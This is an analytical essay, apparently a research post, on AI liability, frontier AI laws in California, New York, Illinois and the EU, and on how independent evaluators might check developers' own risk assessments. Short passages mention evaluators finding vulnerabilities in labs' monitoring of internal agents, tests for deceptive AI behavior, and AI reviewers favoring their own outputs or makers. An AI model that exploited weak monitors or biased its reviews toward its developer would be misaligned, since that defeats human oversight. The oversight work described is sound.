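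The need to prove causation can also encourage developers to release models in a more dangerous way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, which may show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law at least partly offsets this incentive, because a court could find the developer careless for publishing the weights without a good reason.

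Makers of cars and chemicals have similar reasons not to look for dangers, but regulators can require them to test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is more troubling for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. Weil also sees knowledge of the risks as concentrated among developers, but treats this as an argument for liability. They disagree partly about whether developers already have that knowledge or still have to find it.

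Changing the liability rules could help. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, count such work as evidence of care, or adopt strict liability for some dangers. Strict liability would make evidence of carelessness less important, but Ramakrishnan replies that evidence of causation would become more damaging.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that failed to investigate or to hire independent evaluators. In the example, doubling the damages for an untested agent would raise the cost of not testing to $1.2 million, just enough to make the test worthwhile. But if the developer thought the flaw was half as likely as it really was, damages would have to be about 2.7 times as high. He doubts that such changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate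 their risks and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

He also warns that liability can encourage recklessness after an accident. A developer that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may release another risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Can insurers judge the risk better?

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked whether liability would work on developers who don't believe AI is dangerous. Weil conceded that liability alone wouldn't make someone like Yann LeCun especially cautious. He would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to judge the risk.

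Insurance turns a possible future loss into a bill the developer has to pay now. In the earlier model with a single developer, where the expected harm is 100/(1+x), suppose the law requires insurance for all of the harm, and the insurer can observe the developer's care and charges a premium equal to the true expected harm. The developer will then spend the right amount on care, $9 million, whatever it believes about the risk and however few assets it has.

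The insurance has to be compulsory. A developer with λ = 0.5 would value a $10 million policy at only $5 million, and one that couldn't pay for an accident anyway would value it even less. The insurer also has to know how careful the developer is. If the premium doesn't depend on care, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to spend anything on it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

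If the insurer estimates the harm at half its true size, the developer will take as much care as an uninsured, optimistic developer with λ = 0.5. Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer's estimate is more accurate than the developer's. Weil expects it to be, because an insurer loses money if it charges too little.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), some insurers have audited companies' safety practices and paid for safety research, but others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to meet safety requirements only on paper. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because market pressure is weakest and psychological biases are strongest in those cases.

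Competition between insurers can bring the bias back. If a developer buys the cheapest of several policies, that insurer's estimate of the risk will tend to be too low, as the estimate was when a company chose among five designs for its agent.

Insurers of frequent accidents would soon notice such a mistake from the claims they received, but insurers of rare catastrophes could go on making it for decades. If a catastrophe had a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, an insurer that charged half the right premium would have about a 90% chance of getting through 20 years without a claim. It would look well run, and a competitor that charged the right premium would lose customers to it.

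An insurer can also be judgment-proof. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that someone might use AI to release an even more destructive virus. An insurer that could pay only a small part of such a loss would have little reason to charge for the rest. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually limit how much they will pay, and Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from companies' policies.

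Trout would therefore have the law require insurance only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Developers would then pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to watch one another. The proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs would create a similar incentive by making leading AI companies jointly liable for any catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't pay. Rivals understand the technology and may notice when a developer overrates its own safeguards, but they are less likely to correct optimism that the whole industry shares.

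The government could also provide the insurance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay it fees based on a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The scoring could discourage developers from knowingly underestimating the risks. But if they sincerely believed their low estimates, their honest answers would still make the fees too low.

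Potential victims may also bear the cost of insurance. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could leave them worse off if it made insuring against injury much more expensive and improved safety only a little.

Compulsory insurance would still require the regulator to make a difficult estimate. In the version Weil described to AXRP, the regulator would decide the worst harm a model could do and require that much cover, and the developer could release the model if it found a policy it could afford. The insurer and the developer, not the regulator, would work out which precautions were worth their cost. But if the regulator set the worst case at $10 billion when the true figure was $1 trillion, the premium would reflect only the first $10 billion.

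## How far do current laws rely on assessments written by developers?

Under the main laws on frontier models, the developer writes the risk assessment and usually decides how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers have so far mostly avoided giving regulators tasks that would require them to estimate the danger themselves, such as writing safety rules or deciding how much insurance a developer must buy.

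A law relies most on developers' risk assessments if it only requires developers to publish them and leaves readers to judge their accuracy. It relies on them less if it also penalizes developers for breaking their own safety plans, and least if an official, auditor or court judges a developer's estimate against a standard that the developer didn't write.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies mainly to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities and which safeguards it will then apply. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential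 summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The company must then follow its own framework. But SB 53 sets no limit on risk and doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to reject an assessment. The developer picks its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule allows revisions like Anthropic's August changes to its research and weapons thresholds.

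The effect of requiring a company to follow its framework depends on how the company words the framework. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards if it "determines" that its agent can break into most hospital networks. It sincerely estimates that the agent can break into 40% of them, but the true figure is 60%. The company can leave out the safeguards without violating its framework. If it had instead promised safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a named test, an outsider could check whether it kept its promise.

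The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An agent that destroyed $100 million of a hospital's records and injured nobody would fall far short of that. The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow, so a developer whose model breaks into another company's systems may not have to report the break-in.

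New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of the wording of California's law. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial services department can also add reporting requirements.

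Lawmakers in New York and California had considered relying less on developers. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban. Either ban would have let a court overrule a developer's opinion that its model was safe enough, but neither state's current law includes such a ban.

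### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, SB 315, which also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, a step that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the company from tying the auditor's pay to the result. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

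Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these as compliance audits. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements for frameworks and reports, and assesses its internal controls. The list of required contents does not include an assessment of whether the company's risk estimate is right.

An auditor might try to judge whether a company's risk assessment is accurate, because the requirements being audited include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Confirming that the company obeyed the ban would require some view of how large the risk is. A more cautious auditor could check only that the company wrote an assessment and followed its own procedures.

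The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously. The companies may have wanted an outside check, or expected the audits to cost them little.

In September 2026, California provided for a more demanding check but didn't require anyone to use it. SB 813 gives a state agency until 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants would have to show expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and would propose their own tests and methods. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

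SB 813 explicitly makes hiring a verifier voluntary for developers. If someone later sues over harm from a model, an audit done to one of the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has some reason to pay for an audit, but a developer that underestimates its model's danger will also underestimate the value of that evidence.

### The European Union

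The EU's AI Act (2024) gives officials more power to disagree with a developer. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce the risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The developer can show that it complies by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

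Under that chapter, the developer still writes its own framework and decides what level of risk is acceptable. But it must define that level in advance and leave a safety margin for errors in its estimates. In a report to the European Commission, it must justify its decision to go ahead and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must usually also involve independent evaluators.

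The Commission can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the results give it serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to add safeguards, and it can have the model restricted or withdrawn where necessary. It doesn't have to prove that the developer lied or was careless. Its power to enforce these duties began in August 2026. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk, so the Commission has to decide in each case how much risk is acceptable.

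### Washington

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Federal law could also override the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and by its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. The draft federal bill on Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law. If Congress passed such a bill without creating federal duties, American developers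 would be left mainly with the accord and their liability for harm.

| Regime | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who may check the assessment | If it is sincere but wrong | Degree of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developer | Attorney general, by suing | Fine possible if the statement was unreasonable | Developer's own plan |
| RAISE Act, New York | Developer | Attorney general, by suing | Fine possible if the statement was unreasonable | Developer's own plan |
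| SB 315, Illinois | Developer | Yearly auditor; attorney general, by suing | Fine possible if the statement was unreasonable | Developer's own plan, with an audit |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Nobody | A verifier, if the developer hires one | No penalty | Outside standard, but optional |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer, unless the Commission objects | Commission and its experts; usually outside evaluators | Fine possible if negligent; Commission can require safeguards | Own plan, with an outside judgment in reserve |
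| White House Accord | Company | External auditor | No legal penalty | Own controls, by promise only |

### Can a sincere mistake lead to a fine?

The three state laws penalize large developers for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking their own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Illinois also penalizes a company that skips its audit. The ban on false statements exempts statements that are sincere and reasonable in the circumstances.

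The exemption requires a developer's estimate to be both honest and reasonable. A court could find a low risk estimate unreasonable and fine the company if its managers honestly believed the estimate but ignored their own test results to reach it. The company owes nothing under these laws if its managers investigated properly and were still wrong.

The exemption was one of several amendments that narrowed California's SB 53, according to the California State Assembly. In New York, the same wording made the law stricter on this point. An earlier text had banned only false statements that a developer made knowingly, according to National Law Review, so a developer that sincerely underestimated its risks could not have broken that rule.

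A court would still have to decide what a reasonable developer would have concluded, with few agreed methods to compare against. Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI speeds up its research shows how hard that could be. The estimate was probably reasonable. It's less clear whether the public report misled readers by omitting how close the figure was to the company's threshold. A court also might not treat this as a statement about catastrophic risk at all. In *Omnicare*, the US Supreme Court considered a similar question about opinions given to investors.

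The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million while the bill was before the legislature. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the state first planned, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has the same maximums as New York. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to these fines.

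The managers in the earlier example, who knew that their agent was dangerous, would have lost $3 million in sales by admitting it. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter them from lying, even if they were certain to be caught. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for a careless assessment.

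None of the state fines depends on how dangerous the model is. A developer that accurately reports a 15% chance of catastrophe and releases the model anyway commits no violation if its framework allows the release. Victims can sue, because all three laws leave existing liability in place, but the developer still decides how careful to be based on its own estimate of that liability.

Employees may be able to expose an honest mistake sooner than a court could. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, even if managers have broken no rule. That could help in a company where engineers estimate the risk to be much higher than managers do, as happened at NASA. New York's amended act does not include this protection.

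### Reasons to rely on developers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of the report that Weil and Arnold commented on. It recommends that the state "trust but verify", with lawmakers drawing on the industry's expertise but also having a way to check its safety claims independently. It also acknowledges that there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation. A legislature that fixed a test today might make every developer optimize for a bad measure. If developers publish their own methods first, officials can compare them and later require the better ones.

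Speed is another reason, since a developer can revise its own framework in days. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. Companies change their models almost weekly, he writes, and many legal thresholds based on computing power did not cover the first reasoning models, which improved through extra training after the main training run.

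A full account of how a model could help someone build a weapon, or how to get around its filters, would be useful to an attacker. The state laws therefore let developers redact published documents to protect public safety and cybersecurity, as well as trade secrets. Developers must keep the unredacted versions for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

These are good reasons to have the developer write the assessment, but weaker reasons to let it also decide how much risk is acceptable. That decision depends on how much danger the public is willing to bear, which a developer has no special knowledge of. Confidentiality justifies withholding some details from the public, but not from an official who has promised to keep them secret.

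### Reasons not to

Under SB 53 and the laws copied from it, a developer's assessment determines which safeguards its own framework requires, so the developer has the same kind of reason as the German banks to rate the danger as low. Unlike the banking rules, these laws also let the developer decide which safeguards each rating requires.

The duty to follow a published plan can also discourage ambitious plans, because a company that promises less is less likely to break its promises. Suppose one company promises to test its models for 20 dangers and finishes 19 tests, while another promises five and finishes all five. The first company has broken its framework and could be fined, even though it ran 14 more tests than the second, which complied.

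Penalties for false statements might discourage developers from discussing risk. In the comments on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argues that such a penalty is still worth having if the law also forces companies to discuss catastrophic risk in enough detail, as SB 53 probably does. According to the comments, companies already had reasons to avoid the subject.

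Some proposals would have relied even more on developers or their chosen certifiers by offering developers protection from lawsuits. Under Ball's plan, developers who volunteered for oversight by government-authorized private bodies wouldn't be liable when customers misused their models. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have gone further, giving developers immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law dropped the immunity.

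Ball's private bodies would at least apply a standard of their own. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that a state senator introduced in February, would have required much less. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for critical harms only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. It would not have been liable for a catastrophe whose risk it had sincerely but carelessly underestimated.

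## Can outsiders use developers' knowledge without adopting their conclusions?

Outsiders can use what a developer knows if the developer gives its test results, logs and training records to an external evaluator that gains nothing from a low risk estimate. The evaluator would then decide how dangerous the model is. But if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator also has a reason to be lenient.

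### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose their auditors and paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors apparently never took them.

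Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, which they ran with the regulator. They randomly picked about half the plants and changed four things about their audits:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
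- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules and reported more pollution at those under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change.

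Plants under the new rules then polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Part of the estimated difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

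Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. This evidence is weaker, though, because every auditor under the new rules got the bonus scheme at once. The researchers also think the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat readings.

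### What AI evaluators could copy

Auditors in Gujarat were making up numbers, whereas an evaluator at an AI company may be honest but too generous. Random assignment and central payment should help with both problems, because they remove the reason to want a particular answer. A bonus for accuracy may do less against sincere bias, since bonuses didn't remove the bias of the debaters or of the advisers who valued a company.

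A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer at random, and pay the evaluators from a fee on all developers. The main difficulty is that evaluators need time to learn how a company works. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on one question. So an evaluator could stay with a developer for a few years before being replaced. But rotation alone is unlikely to be enough, because Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its auditors still lied.

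A second team could also rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, or reread a fifth of the transcripts it relied on. If the evaluator had misreported five results, the second team would have a 67% chance of checking at least one of them.

Paying teams for agreement works for facts that can be measured again, such as whether an agent broke into a test network in 12 of 200 attempts. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe that way. Two teams might agree on it only because they share an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, paying for agreement would reward the mistake. It would be safer to tie pay to the accuracy of the reported facts and pay a flat fee for the estimate of catastrophic risk.

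### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The first evaluators had little freedom. METR worked on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it asked people not to describe that work as an audit. When METR studied four companies in early 2026, each company still decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.

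In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

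UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Evaluators must be independent of the company, so they can't, for example, hold its shares or take its funding (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*).

So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

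Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the organizations good choices but thinks the terms fall short of the pledge.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks inside the company from early December, studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and cheating. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work. It approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

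OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI shelved a dangerous model after Transluce studied it, the public might never learn what Transluce found. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under such a rule, Feynman might have had to leave out much of what NASA's engineers told him. But Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI isn't allowed to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

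AI safety researchers complained that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting, adds that evaluators must involve OpenAI's management before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved in advance, and that they can't read the company's internal chat. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, said the program treats auditors like contractors hired for specific tasks. OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for such work and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

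| | Gujarat, new rules | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| Who pays for the work | A central pool | Not Anthropic | Not OpenAI, except for computing and equipment |
| Limits on the report | None on reporting readings to the regulator | Redactions in set categories | Redactions, and nothing public on internal-only models |
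| Random repeat checks | 20% of readings | None announced | None announced |

In these two arrangements, the evaluators' dependence on the companies for access is therefore a bigger weakness than money. A developer that dislikes a report can invite a different evaluator next time. The developer's right to redact is also a weakness. Anthropic, whose terms are good by industry standards, still redacted key evidence from METR's October report on the company's research speed.

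### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Embedded evaluators have found problems that a company's staff missed. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

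The companies' responses are harder to trace. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from the previous three and a half years and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that the company attributed to the finding.

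Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so they probably ignored fewer than 86%, but an outsider can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. Of 211 findings that the authors could trace, 40 had some documented influence on policymakers, and only one case involved binding action.

Gujarat's plants had a stronger reason to respond. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them at least once. More honest audits made such penalties more likely for the worst polluters, and those plants cut their pollution most. Even a fully independent evaluator may change little if nobody can act on its report.

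### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims is premature because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants evaluators to act more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence, and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had interpreted everything correctly.

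This would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only "the risk is low", nobody can tell whether its investigation was thorough or lenient toward the developer. When METR published its chart of Anthropic's progress, dprkay could redraw it and propose a different explanation. Cotra adds that a catastrophe would harm scientists outside the industry, but they gain much less than company employees from faster development, so they might set different standards.

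The most useful evidence may also help competitors or attackers. Cotra accepts that some redactions are necessary. The evaluator could give the redacted parts to a government body that must keep them confidential, and state publicly how much each conclusion depends on them.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, puts more weight on verifying companies' claims. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use these levels to judge how far to trust a verdict when the evidence must stay secret. Current reviews are far from the top level because they still rely on the company to answer questions honestly.

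### Forecasts that outsiders can score

A developer can also let others check its judgment by registering forecasts before a test. The evaluator should choose the tasks, because otherwise the developer could pick ones it already knows how to predict. If the developer gave its agent a 5% chance of failing each of 100 tasks and the agent failed ten of them, the estimate would look too low, since a true rate of 5% would produce ten or more failures only about 3% of the time. After several rounds, a regulator would know roughly how far to adjust the developer's figures.

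Scoring can also reward honesty. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster always expects the lowest penalty when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 10% and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.09, but if she says 5%, she expects 0.0925.

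But the difference is tiny. If a developer gained $3 million by giving the lower figure in a single forecast, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion per penalty point to make the lie unprofitable. Scores are therefore more useful for measuring a developer's bias than for deterring dishonesty. But a bias measured on small failures may not apply to catastrophes.

### Incident reports, staff warnings and appointed critics

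Incident reports give outsiders facts that developers didn't produce to support an argument about safety. In American aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI could collect cases such as an agent's blocked attempts to enter a network.

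The number of reports can mislead, however. If a careful company detects and reports 18 of its 20 incidents, it would look worse than a careless one that detects and reports 12 of its 40. A regulator would need to plant some test incidents to learn what share each company notices.

Legal protection for employees who report dangers lets outsiders hear a second judgment based on the developer's private information. But the employees who come forward are a skewed sample. Interviews with randomly chosen employees would show more accurately what the staff think, which is one reason OpenAI's list of approved contacts matters.

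A company can also appoint someone to argue against its own assessment. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that people came up with more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate. A critic who believes the model is dangerous may therefore be more useful than one who has only been told to say so. Outsiders can learn from the critic's work too. METR received a draft of an internal review for its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

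### AI models as reviewers of their makers

An AI model can read far more records than six evaluators can, and a company may be more willing to show trade secrets to it than to people who might later join a competitor. Mythos 5's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report shows that a model can find fault with its developer, but it doesn't show how many other faults the model missed or played down.

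In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models or people. Training that made the models better at recognizing their own writing strengthened this preference. A model's preference for its own text isn't the same as loyalty to a company, but it could affect the model's assessment of a risk report if the developer had used the same model to draft it.

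*DarkBench*, by Kran and colleagues (2025), tested favoritism toward companies more directly. It included questions about the merits of different developers' products, and some models favored their own makers' products. Newer models may behave differently, and recommending a product isn't the same as judging a safety argument.

A developer could test its AI reviewer for bias by giving it many copies of the same risk report, half with the developer's name on them and half with a competitor's. If the model rated the copies with the developer's name as safer, outsiders could measure the bias and allow for it. But the model might recognize the test, or recognize whose report it was regardless of the name on it.

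Using another company's model as the reviewer would remove bias toward the developer but might introduce bias against a rival. It would also expose private records to a competitor, unless the reviewer ran on computers the competitor couldn't access. Models trained on much of the same text may miss the same problems, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence. For now, AI reviewers seem better suited to finding records that people should read than to deciding whether a model is safe.

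### The evaluators' own biases

Evaluators have interests too. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, but it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026. Donors who worry about AI may find an alarming report more valuable than a dull one, and people who join an evaluator probably worry more about AI than the average engineer. Both could push METR's estimates of risk too high. Its record doesn't clearly show such a bias, since it has agreed with several of Anthropic's low ratings and its team expected a smaller speed-up in research than it found. But nobody has scored enough of METR's forecasts to rule out bias.

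There are also few evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public hears about both. Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk, because each one is another place from which sensitive information could be stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, but it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

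Training more evaluators would take time, and until then companies will keep hiring many of the people who could do the work. Random assignment is less useful in a small field, because choosing randomly between two organizations does little to stop either from building a reputation for leniency or alarm. Repeat checks would still help. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched a second reading, so exaggerating a plant's pollution would have cost them money, just as hiding it did.

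Evaluators could start with a small version of this, in which two organizations receive the same evidence from a developer and write down their estimates before comparing them. A third would do the same for a random sample of the cases. If one organization's estimates were consistently higher or lower than the others', readers would know to look more closely at its reasons.
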